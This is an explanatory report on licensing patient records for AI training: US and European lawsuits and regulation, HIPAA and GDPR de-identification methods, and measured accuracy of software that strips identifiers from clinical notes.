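Matt Dinerstein was an inpatient at the University of Chicago's hospital twice in June 2015. Under a 2016 agreement, the University sent Google the records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016, and Google used them to build models that predict readmission and other medical events. The records kept the dates of service and included doctors' free-text notes. The other hospital in the study, at the University of California, San Francisco, left out both. Dinerstein sued the University of Chicago and Google in 2019. He argued that Google could match the dates against location data from his phone, although he did not allege that it had done so.

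In 2020 Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer accepted an important part of the plaintiff's case. She found he had plausibly alleged that the University sold protected health information. The records could count as protected because they contained exact dates and, he said, no expert had properly found the risk of identifying patients to be very small. The University argued that a sale requires a payment of money. Pallmeyer disagreed because HIPAA's definition covers any direct or indirect remuneration. The licence to use Google's trained models appeared to qualify, and it was plainly not a fee for the cost of preparing the data.

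Dinerstein's other arguments were less successful. The hospital's admission form promised that "all efforts" would go into protecting his privacy, but Pallmeyer found the phrase too indefinite to enforce because the form didn't specify those efforts. Similar phrases in a licence may be unenforceable for the same reason. On the same form, Dinerstein had accepted that research on his records might have commercial value and that he would receive none of it, but he still claimed a royalty from the defendants. Pallmeyer found no authority that HIPAA gives patients a property interest in their health data, and held that he could not base an injury on Google's gain alone. He could show no financial loss, and she dismissed the whole case.

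The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 11 July 2023, but for a different reason. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not suffered the kind of concrete injury required to sue in federal court. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), the judges considered a broken promise insufficient without actual harm. They thought the risk of re-identification too speculative, partly because Google had agreed in the contract not to identify anyone and had not tried to do so.

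The appeals court therefore never decided whether the University had broken HIPAA or its promises to patients. Pallmeyer's reasoning about payment is still a reason for caution when a hospital accepts a free model in return for a limited data set, since the US health department can enforce HIPAA even if no patient was injured. Her reasoning does not bind other courts, however, and she was judging only whether the allegations were plausible. The ban on re-identification helped to defeat the lawsuit, but a patient has almost no way to find out whether a company has broken the ban.

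### Lawsuits since 2023

Some later plaintiffs have got further, mostly where they could allege that a company had sent identifiable information to others. Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge let a customer of Nebula, a DNA-testing company, sue under the Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act. She alleged that trackers on its website had passed her genetic information to Microsoft, Google and Meta. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that an Illinois judge refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against Veradigm, a record-software firm, over information about patient-portal visitors that allegedly went to Google. These rulings only allow the cases to continue, and neither concerned a data licence.

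Tempus AI is being sued over genetic data it acquired by buying another company. In February 2025 it bought Ambry Genetics, a genetic-testing firm, for $600 million and received a database covering hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Tempus AI Faces Class Action Cases for Collection of Genetic Information* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that Tempus used their genetic information to train AI models and licensed it to drug companies without the written consent that Illinois law requires. One complaint, *Barone et al v. Tempus AI Inc. et al* (2026), disputes the companies' public claims that they disclose only de-identified genetic information.

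Fisher Phillips' *AI Company's Acquisition of Genetic Testing Firm Sparks Landmark Privacy Lawsuit* reports the allegation that Tempus licensed the data to more than 70 companies through agreements worth over $1.1 billion. Those numbers match what Tempus has reported for its whole data business, so they are probably a poor measure of what Ambry's records earned. A federal court in Illinois consolidated several of the cases in April 2026, and Proskauer's *Recent Class Actions Expose Data Privacy Risk in Acquisitions in Healthcare* dates the most recent complaint to June. Crowell & Moring's *Genetic Data and Artificial Intelligence Training Following Acquisitions* frames the central question as whether old consent forms and de-identification methods are adequate when a new owner uses the data for AI. Until a court decides this, a buyer of genetic data should read the consent form that patients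 signed.

Other cases concern AI note-taking tools, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025 after reading in his notes that he had agreed to a recording. He says nobody asked him. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reported that Sharp began using the Abridge tool that April. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording, and ArcaMax reported that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation. The case was still open when eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a similar suit, filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Abridge's website offers a script for asking permission, so the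 dispute is largely about whether clinicians used one.

Two more suits emerged in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a Pittsburgh case alleging that such tools violate Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is the most relevant to training data. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin describes a parent's claim that recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products without parents' proper consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

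Patients may also struggle to find out what a tool recorded. A judge in Washington state ruled in 2026 that they had no right to the exam-room audio, which the judge likened to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Agreeing to a recording for one's own medical note is different from agreeing to its use in a product, so a company that wants to train on recordings should ask the hospital for the wording that patients heard or signed, and check that it mentions training.

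### Permits in Europe

The European Union is building a public system for access to health data, the European Health Data Space, under *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025). Each member state will have a health data access body that decides who may use records for research and other secondary purposes. Hospitals and other holders must then supply the data rather than wait for a better offer, which should make exclusive deals like the one between Tempus and Pathos harder to sustain.

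According to De Barros's *The European Health Data Space* (2024), a developer will look for suitable datasets in a catalogue and apply for a permit. If the access body approves, it and the data holders will prepare the records, and the developer will analyse them inside a secure computing environment. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists conditions for a permit: the applicant needs a permitted purpose, a legal basis and suitable expertise, and the data must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

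Knowledge Ecology International (2026) explains that records about individuals will be available only if anonymised or pseudonymised, and that applicants must justify needing pseudonymised ones. Banned purposes include advertising and insurance discrimination, but developers may train and test medical algorithms, including for commercial products. A developer will still have to get its model out of the secure environment. It will presumably face the same difficulty as in a private seller's workspace, because the access body must be satisfied that the model does not reveal any patients.

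European patients will have a right to opt out of secondary use, although de Barros notes that countries may make some opted-out data available in certain cases. Most of the system has yet to start. The following timetable combines milestones from a flyer by Portugal's health-service agency, SPMS (2025), with dates from A&O Shearman.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Regulation enters into force |
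| March 2027 | It starts to apply generally; detailed rules for permits and secure environments are due |
| March 2029 | Access for research and other secondary uses, for most kinds of data |
| March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic and similar data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the Union can connect to the system |

A developer that needs European records before 2029 must still use existing national systems or negotiate with a hospital.

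### A public utility for health data

An American proposal goes further in some respects but has no legal force. In *Governing real-world health data as a public utility* (*Science*, March 2026), Haendel, Ahern and colleagues argue that the United States should treat health data as shared infrastructure, like electricity or water. According to UNC Health's summary, the government would set and enforce standards, utility boards would govern access, and patients and communities would have a formal role in oversight. Privacy protections like HIPAA's would extend to health apps, wearable devices and genetic data.

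Haendel describes the model as "government-regulated, community-owned" and federated, which means that institutions would follow common rules but keep their own data instead of moving it into one national database. Emily Pfaff, another author, says that research repositories now lack guaranteed funding and that important ones eventually degrade or disappear, whereas a utility would have long-term investment.

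Two of the authors work for Truveta, which licenses hospital records, and three for Datavant, whose products link health datasets. Their participation suggests that at least some firms could accept more regulation, but a well-funded national infrastructure might also bring them business. The comparison with electricity is also limited because hospital records, unlike units of power, vary in quality, and a utility board would need to decide who pays for cleaning them. Europe's system at least has permit rules, penalties and dates against which people can judge it.

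### The case for private licensing

Private licensing is already available, which is a large practical advantage. The Shandong liver-disease records, for example, went unused until the hospital found a buyer for them. A public body might eventually have approved the same use, but a hospital with no prospect of payment has little reason to clean old records or find staff to explain them. Contracts can also cover needs that a standard permit may not, such as extra labels or yearly updates on the same patients.

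Sagkriotis (2025), in *Trust and Trade*, criticises how companies profit from patient data but accepts much of this argument. He separates profit from recovering the cost of curation, secure systems and legal compliance. Drug companies also need data from ordinary care to monitor the safety of medicines already on sale. He adds that failing to share records can harm patients by delaying improvements in treatment. This is a good argument for sharing, but it does not establish who should receive any profit left after costs.

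### What patients accept

The British evidence that Sagkriotis reviews suggests that people care a great deal about who uses their data. In 2024, between 72% and 83% of people trusted the National Health Service (NHS) to keep their data secure, while surveys found much lower trust in drug and technology companies. A systematic review from the same year found widespread discomfort with commercial access, especially for marketing or insurance. People were more willing to share when they trusted the organisation, saw a public benefit and knew of clear safeguards. These attitudes mostly concern a public health service, and Americans, whose records already pass through many private companies, may feel differently.

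*Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a recent American survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, in which people were less willing to use AI for health care if it needed their personal data. The survey bears on the question only indirectly, because it concerns data people would type into a tool themselves rather than data a hospital sells without asking them.

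Patients' reactions can also depend on when they learn of a deal. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by sharing 1.6 million patient records with Google's DeepMind to develop and test an app. The regulator criticised the trust, among other things, for not telling patients enough. Sagkriotis warns that when patients lose trust, more of them opt out of sharing, which makes the remaining records less representative. Keeping a licence secret can therefore worsen the data available to later developers.

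He proposes public registers showing who received data, for what purpose and at what price, and voting seats for patients on the boards that approve access. He also wants a fixed share of commercial proceeds to go to patient support, public health or the data systems themselves. At the Pathos prices, a pooled payment makes more sense than individual ones. A 5% share of the $100 fee would be $5 per record. Sending it to each patient might cost nearly as much, and someone would have to know who the patients are. Across 500,000 records, the same share would come to $2.5 million, which could pay for a useful service for people with Alzheimer's disease.

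## Removing identifiers from tables and codes

Once the licence is signed, the hospital or its vendor has to de-identify Ruth's record and the thousands of others in the dataset. HIPAA allows two methods. Safe Harbor requires removing the fixed list of identifiers, and Expert Determination requires an expert to find that the risk of re-identification is very small. *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS, 2012) explains how to apply both. Both methods cover free text as well as tables, but identifiers are much easier to find in a column headed "date of birth" than in a doctor's note.

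### Safe Harbor

The hospital has to remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members. In the eCFR, they are:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except for some three-digit ZIP codes
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan and account numbers
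- certificate and licence numbers
- serial numbers of vehicles and of devices
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and similar images
- any other number, characteristic or code that is unique to the person

Keeping part of an identifier also breaks the rule. HHS gives the examples of a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number.

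The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the ZIP codes that begin with those digits have more than 20,000 people in total. Otherwise it must change the digits to 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that had too few people in the 2000 census, but tells hospitals to use newer population figures where they exist. A buyer should ask which census the seller used.

The hospital groups patients over 89 into a single category of 90 or older and must also obscure any date that would reveal their age. In HHS's example, the record of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 lists the birth year as "on or before 1920".

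Ruth's record would change as follows.

| Field | Hospital's record | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Adler | Removed |
| Home | Town and five-digit ZIP code | Iowa, first three digits |
| Date of birth | 3 May 1953 | 1953 |
| Age | 71 | 71 |
| Stay | 9 to 13 February 2025 | 2025, four nights |
| Blood test | White-cell count, with date and time | White-cell count, 2025 |
| Record number | The hospital's own number | Removed |
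| Occupation | Retired teacher | Retired teacher |
| Diagnoses | Scleroderma, pneumonia | Scleroderma, pneumonia |

The hospital keeps her occupation in the record because thousands of people in Iowa share it. If she had been president of the state university, the hospital would have had to remove that title.

Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must not have "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from what remains after all 18 kinds of identifier are removed. HHS takes this to mean clear and direct knowledge, and the university president is one of its examples. A hospital would also fail the condition if it knew that a record described a multiple birth that had been in the news, or that the researcher receiving the data would recognise a relative's series of operations, or if someone told it that the buyer had a table for matching records to names. Merely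 knowing that researchers have published methods of re-identification does not count.

This condition covers obvious cases, but it doesn't require the hospital to look for less obvious ones. A hospital that never searches its data for patients who stand out may therefore have nothing to disclose, even if a search might have given it a reason not to release the records.

### What Safe Harbor leaves in

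The smallest area the ZIP rule allows has just over 20,000 people. If they were spread evenly over 80 birth years and two sexes, there would be about 125 people of each sex born in each year. If Ruth lived there, someone who knew only her birth year, sex and ZIP prefix would therefore have about 125 people to choose from.

However, Safe Harbor lets the hospital keep the diagnosis. If Ruth has a disease that affects one person in 1,000, the chance that none of the other 124 people in her group has it is 0.999¹²⁴, or about 88%. The chance is higher for rarer diseases, such as scleroderma. Anyone who knows that she has the disease and went to that hospital can probably pick out her record.

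Ruth would be harder to identify in a more populous area. A ZIP prefix with 800,000 people would have 5,000 in each group, about five of whom would have the disease.

HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of Americans have a unique combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. For full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, the estimate is over 50%. Safe Harbor therefore greatly reduces the risk from someone who has only demographic details, such as a stranger with a voter list. It protects Ruth much less from a neighbour, an employer or a member of her online support group who already knows what disease she has.

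Rahimzadeh notes that a fixed list is practical because different hospitals will apply it in much the same way, but warns that fixed rules can go out of date as technology makes matching easier. She compares them with California's consumer privacy law, whose test is whether data can reasonably be linked to a person. That standard can take account of who receives the data, but a company could exploit its flexibility to do less. HIPAA's flexible option is Expert Determination.

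### Expert Determination

The expert needs no particular degree or certificate. If HHS investigates, it will look at the expert's training and their experience of de-identifying health data. The law requires the expert to document the methods and results, and a buyer should ask for that document along with the expert's CV.

An expert usually begins by working out which details a recipient could match to a named person. HHS suggests considering how stable a detail is, where else it appears next to a name, and how much it sets the patient apart. Ruth's birth date never changes, and it appears in public registers. Her white-cell count may be unusual, but it will be different next week, and few people outside the hospital have a list of white-cell counts with names. The price of a register can matter too. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter registers were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000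 in Wisconsin, so an expert might have judged the same data riskier in North Carolina.

The expert then recommends changes to the data. Suppression deletes a field, a value or a whole record. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as 70–74 for Ruth's age. Perturbation replaces a value with a different but equally precise one, so Ruth's age might become 72. Afterwards the expert measures the risk again, and it can take several rounds before the expert and the hospital agree on a version.

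HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they have. Experts often borrow thresholds from public agencies. The US Medicare agency doesn't allow researchers to publish counts of one to ten patients, so the smallest group they can report is 11. The European Medicines Agency has used a maximum risk of 0.09, or about one in 11, for the clinical trial reports it publishes. Both thresholds apply to material that anyone can read. An expert might accept smaller groups for a file that ten named engineers will use inside the seller's system, though HHS says that a data use agreement doesn't replace the expert's finding that the risk is very small.

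A buyer should also ask whether the expert's risk figure is a maximum or an average. Suppose 1,000 patients are in groups of 100 and another patient is unique. The average chance of a correct match is about 1%, but for the unique patient it is 100%.

HIPAA sets no expiry date for an expert determination, but some experts add one based on how quickly they expect computing and outside data sources to change. When the date passes, data already released does not automatically stop being de-identified, but an expert has to consider whether later releases to the same recipient need different treatment. This matters for contracts that include updates, like the one between Tempus and Pathos.

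### k-anonymity

An expert can use k-anonymity to set a limit. A table is k-anonymous if each record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows only those details then has at most a 1/k chance of matching a person to the right record, or about 9% when k = 11.

The following example has 58 pneumonia patients from one ZIP area, with one record each. The quasi-identifiers are sex and age.

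| Sex | Age band | Patients | Wider age band | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 65–69 | 14 | 65–69 | 14 |
| Women | 70–74 | 6 | 70–79 | 15 |
| Women | 75–79 | 9 | 70–79 | 15 |
| Men | 65–69 | 12 | 65–69 | 12 |
| Men | 70–74 | 13 | 70–79 | 17 |
| Men | 75–79 | 4 | 70–79 | 17 |

With five-year bands, three of the six groups are smaller than 11. Ruth is one of six women aged 70–74, so a guess at her record has a one in six chance of being right. Merging the two older bands leaves four groups, the smallest with 12 patients. The chance of guessing Ruth's record correctly falls to one in 15, but the model can no longer learn any difference between a patient of 71 and one of 78.

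The expert could instead delete the three small groups and keep the narrow bands. That would remove 19 of the 58 patients, including every woman over 69. A model trained on the remaining records would have no examples of patients like Ruth.

The 1/k limit applies to finding the right record, but someone can learn about a patient without finding her record. Suppose all 15 women aged 70–79 have scarred lungs. Ruth's neighbour can't tell which record is hers, but if he knows she is in the file, he knows that her lungs are scarred. If 14 of the 15 have scarring, he can be 93% sure. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive field. But the group with 14 scarred patients still passes with l = 2, because it contains two values. The expert can merge groups further or make the diagnosis vaguer, but the developer is usually buying the data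 for the diagnosis.

The result also depends on which details the expert treats as quasi-identifiers. If the expert leaves out scleroderma and the neighbour knows Ruth has it, she may be the only match in a group that appears to have 15 people. Counting patients rather than records also matters, because a patient with 11 admissions could fill a group by herself.

K-anonymity can be too strict. HHS describes a dataset with a single 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. An expert who doesn't know about the other four will assume he is unique and may delete his record unnecessarily.

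### Date shifting

Developers often need to know the order of events and the time between them. Date shifting keeps both by moving all of a patient's dates by the same secret number of days, with a different number for each patient. If Ruth's number is minus 23, her stay from 9 to 13 February becomes 17 to 21 January, and it still lasts four nights.

Date shifting goes wrong if software shifts each date separately. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes records in which a patient goes home before being admitted, or a changed birth date no longer fits an age mentioned elsewhere. It presents a system that picks one offset per patient and checks the result for consistency. In the paper's tests, the system raised a measure of consistency over time from 46% to 91.9%. Some inconsistencies remained, so a buyer should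 still check a sample for impossible sequences.

Even a single offset loses some information. Ruth was admitted on a Sunday, but her shifted date, 17 January 2025, was a Friday, so a study of weekend admissions would miss her. Shifting by whole weeks would fix that, and limiting the shift to four weeks in either direction would roughly keep the season. But these limits leave only eight nonzero offsets, which makes the real date much easier to guess. Someone who finds Ruth's record and knows one of her real dates can work out the offset and recover all the others.

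Date shifting probably doesn't satisfy Safe Harbor, which bars derivatives of the listed identifiers as well as dates more specific than the year. HHS doesn't discuss shifted dates specifically. A seller who offers shifted dates should have an expert determination that covers them.

### Linkage tokens and joins

To make a linkage token, each organisation puts the patient's name, birth date and sex into a standard format and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly reverse. The same details always produce the same string, so a company holding files from two organisations can match their records.

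A plain hash gives little protection. A recipient who knows which function the hospital used could hash every name and birth date in a voter list and look for Ruth's string. For a town of 3,000 people, this would take a computer a fraction of a second. The two organisations therefore add a secret key to the details before hashing them, and the recipient must not have the key.

HHS treats a code derived from a patient's information without a secret key as an identifier. Safe Harbor generally doesn't allow any code derived from that information, even a keyed one. It allows the hospital to assign an unrelated code, such as a random number, and keep the list that matches codes to patients. But random numbers can't link two organisations' files unless the organisations share that list. Tokens used to link files therefore usually need Expert Determination, which permits keyed hashes as long as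 nobody discloses the key.

Matching on tokens also misses some patients. If the insurer has Ruth under a former surname, or a clerk mistyped her birth date, her two tokens will be completely different. People who change their names are probably missing from joined datasets more often than others.

The licence should require a new determination before each join, because joining two files can single out a patient whom neither file singles out alone. Suppose a hospital's file and an insurer's file are each 11-anonymous. The hospital's file gives Ruth's ZIP area but only a ten-year age band, which places her among 15 women. The insurer's file gives her exact birth year but only her state, which places her among hundreds. The joined record has both her ZIP area and her birth year. The 15 women are spread over ten birth years, an average of 1.5 per year, so Ruth may well be the only one born in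 her year.

HHS gives a similar example, in which an expert releases one file with detailed locations and broad ages and another with broad locations and detailed ages. The expert must first establish that nobody could merge the two to identify a patient, or require a contract that prevents it. Tokens are designed to link records, so files that carry the same token are easy to merge. The new determination therefore has to cover the combined file and account for earlier versions that the buyer already has.

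### The European test

The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. Under its test, records are personal data if someone could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key can still identify its patients. It was less clear whether the coded records are also personal data for a developer who doesn't have the key.

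The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which concerned banking rather than medicine. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters who would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023.

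On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court also held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, so the SRB could not avoid that duty by arguing that Deloitte could not identify anyone.

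The same reasoning should apply to a European hospital that sends coded records to a developer. The hospital still has to tell patients who will receive their data, even if the developer cannot identify them. The developer may be outside the GDPR, but lacking the key is not enough on its own. If the records show a small town, a rare disease and an exact admission date, the developer may have other reasonable means of identifying a patient.

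In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. A company's records would not have become personal data for that company just because a later recipient could identify the people in them. In a joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They argued that it departed from the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

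The member states also rejected the new definition. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that they had agreed to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the GDPR's definition is unchanged.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), the member states' draft, differs from the Commission's proposal on records that a company passes on. If the next recipient can identify the patients, the records count as personal data for both companies, so a developer who sublicensed coded records to a drug company with a large patient database could bring itself under the GDPR. The draft also makes legal bans on identifying people a factor in whether records are personal data. It is less clear how much a promise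 in a private licence would count.

Regulators are already applying the court's approach. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines to replace its predecessor's 2014 opinion on anonymisation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Each buyer therefore has to assess a dataset in light of the other data it holds, rather than rely on the seller's "anonymous" label.

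Genetic data are especially hard to assess this way. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that keeping a dataset away from patients' relatives doesn't stop someone from using the relatives' genetic information to identify a patient. If Ruth's sister had put her DNA profile on a genealogy website, a developer with Ruth's sequence might be able to find the family, even if the hospital had removed everything else that could identify Ruth.

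## Removing identifiers from notes and images

Unlike the tables in Ruth's chart, the admitting doctor's note has no columns for a program to delete. Suppose it contains this sentence:

> Mrs Adler came in on 9 February with her daughter Ellen, who says the Raynaud's is worse since she stopped nifedipine; retired from Lincoln School.

Raynaud's is a circulation problem in the fingers that is common in people with scleroderma, and nifedipine is a drug for it. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital has to remove four identifiers: Adler, 9 February, Ellen (a relative) and Lincoln School (an employer). Suppose its software removes all of them but Ellen, and also removes Raynaud's and nifedipine, which it mistakes for people's names.

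Recall is the share of the identifiers that the software finds, and precision is the share of its removals that really were identifiers. If a note contains four identifiers and the software removes five items, three of which are identifiers, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Low recall exposes patients, while low precision means the software has also deleted other information from the record. Neither figure means much alone, since a program that deleted every word would have perfect recall.

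### How software finds an identifier

The oldest method uses rules. A rule that looks for three digits, a dash and four digits will find most American phone numbers. Word lists can find names and towns, but they miss any name that isn't listed and delete ordinary words that are also names, such as "brown".

A trained tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It classifies each word partly by the words around it, so it can recognise "Adler" as a name after "Mrs" even if that surname was not in the training notes.

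A language model needs only written instructions, and perhaps some examples, to find identifiers. Some developers ask it to return the whole note with the identifiers replaced, but the model may then cut off or alter the rest. Others ask only for a list of identifiers, which an ordinary program then finds in the note and removes.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined a language model with rules and a tagger to find identifiers. The model ran on one workstation, so no text had to leave the site. Burkin compared these components on intensive-care nursing notes from a Boston hospital that contained 844 identifiers.

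| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained tagger alone | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The combination removes anything that either part flags, so it finds more identifiers but also wrongly removes more text. Burkin had adjusted the settings on these notes, so the fairer test used other notes from the same collection, which contained 889 identifiers. The version with the highest recall missed 10 of them, with a precision of 54.3%. A version without the tagger missed 31, with a precision of 83.2%. An older rule-based program missed 24, with the help of word lists that its makers had built from the same collection. When Burkin asked the language model to check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

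These notes already contained invented identifiers in place of the originals, and real ones may be messier.

### Results at a new hospital

Burkin describes an earlier experiment on the same nursing notes in which a tagger trained on a standard research collection found only 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The tagger probably did poorly because it had learned to rely on fuller sentences, and nurses often write in fragments.

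*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in recall on Dutch notes. A tagger trained on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital found 98.9% of the identifying text in 300 other notes from that hospital, about as much as either of two human annotators (98.8% and 98.5%). It found 87.0% in 100 notes from a general practice. A second tagger, trained only on invented notes, found less at the hospital (96.1%) but more at the practice (90.3%). A seller's recall figure is therefore weak evidence of how well its tool will work on notes from a clinic the seller did not test.

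Automated de-identification is particularly weak at finding place names. In *SHIELD* (2026), Posada, Datta and colleagues tested four language models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford, and none found more than 66% of the locations. A smaller model trained on Stanford notes found 79% of the hospital names in notes from Stanford, but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere.

The human annotations used to score de-identification tools can miss identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, where trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all 49 were real identifiers. Most were local terms, such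 as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the name of a hospital tower and codes for operating rooms.

The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. The best model with ordinary instructions had found 97.2% of the identifiers in those notes under the original key, but 84.7% under the corrected one. The drop would be smaller in typical notes. Telling the model which kinds of local term to look for raised the figure to 98.0%. This fix is simple, but someone who knows the hospital has to write the list.

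### Whose names it misses

An average can also hide differences between patients. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained several models on English-language notes with American names, addresses and phone numbers, then tested them on similar English notes with identifiers from other cultures. BERT, a widely used type of tagger, had a recall of 99% on American identifiers, 83% on French ones, 80% on Mandarin and Hindi, 77% on Spanish and 75% on Bengali. Differences between men's and women's names were mostly under five percentage points.

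Training on more varied identifiers largely closed the gap. When the team trained BERT on identifiers from all the groups, its recall was above 99% for each of these five. When they left one group out of the training and tested on it, recall was still at least 98%. A program generated the identifiers from fixed lists, which are less varied than real names, so a hospital with many Bengali patients should still measure recall on those patients' notes.

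### Hiding the ones it misses

The hospital can replace each identifier with a tag such as [NAME] or with a realistic substitute. With tags, a note might begin "Mrs [NAME] came in on [DATE] with her daughter Ellen", and anyone can see that the software missed Ellen. With substitutes, the same note might begin "Mrs Lopez came in on 17 January with her daughter Ellen", and a reader can't tell which name is real. Researchers call this method hiding in plain sight.

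*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* cites evidence that invented substitutes hide about 70% of missed identifiers from human readers. This protection depends on real and invented values looking alike. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) examined this by checking whether software detects both equally often. Substitutes can look realistic for some patients and not others. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that Stanford's system matched the patient's gender when it chose a new name, but not their ethnicity. If most substitutes are English names, a missed Bengali name will stand out, and the software may already miss Bengali names more often than English ones.

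Replacing a name with the same substitute throughout can also expose any mention the software misses. Suppose Ruth's surname appears eight times in her notes, and the software changes seven of them to Lopez but leaves one as Adler. A reader can guess that Adler is her real name. *BRATsynthetic* (2022) describes two alternatives. The software can pick a new name at random for each mention, so that Adler is one of eight different surnames. It can also use a Markov chain, in which each choice depends on the one before, so a name may persist for a while and then change. Both methods make the notes harder to follow, and a model trained on them might not be able to tell whether Mrs Lopez and Mrs Hudson are the same patient.

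### Fifty million identifiers

If a data company held a billion notes with five identifiers in each, software with 99% recall would leave 50 million identifiers in place.

This doesn't mean that 50 million patients could be recognised. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, ran their software on 500 invented Greek discharge notes containing 7,937 identifiers. It left 271 identifiers wholly or partly in place, spread over 210 notes. Of the 271, 199 concerned a hospital, usually its letterhead, and most of the rest were fragments such as a month and year. Only three were complete details linked to a patient: two relatives' phone numbers and a companion's surname. If the same proportion held for the billion notes, about 550,000 of the 50 million missed identifiers would be complete details of this kind. That is still a large number, although someone would have to find them among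 the notes and connect them to a patient.

Patients with more notes are also more likely to have an identifier missed. Hellemans and colleagues describe a collection at the University of California, San Francisco, with more than 130 million de-identified notes from 2.75 million patients, or about 47 each. If every note had five identifiers and the software missed 1% of them at random, a patient with 47 notes would have a 91% chance of at least one remaining. An outside audit of the actual notes found no remaining identifiers except dates, and estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients (about 690 people) could be identified through their shifted dates.

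Safe Harbor does not allow for a 1% miss rate, so a buyer of notes cleaned by software should ask for an expert determination that covers the text and the errors the expert expects in it.

### When the story identifies the patient

A note can identify someone even after the software has removed everything it should. Suppose Ruth's doctor wrote that her farmhouse burned down on the day of her daughter's wedding. The sentence contains no name, date or place, but many people in her town would know it was about her. Medical details can also identify a patient. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* lists rare diagnoses like Ruth's, an unusual series of procedures and a particular combination of drugs.

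*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that turns a psychiatric case into a diagram of symptoms, treatments and dates, changes the personal circumstances, and has a language model write a new account from the result. Five psychiatrists compared rewritten cases with the originals and scored, from 1 to 5, the risk that an insider would recognise the patient. The average was 1.54, against 2.80 for cases that a language model had rewritten without the diagram. In the one case that two psychiatrists scored 3 under the new system, the reason was a rare diagnosis, which the system keeps on purpose.

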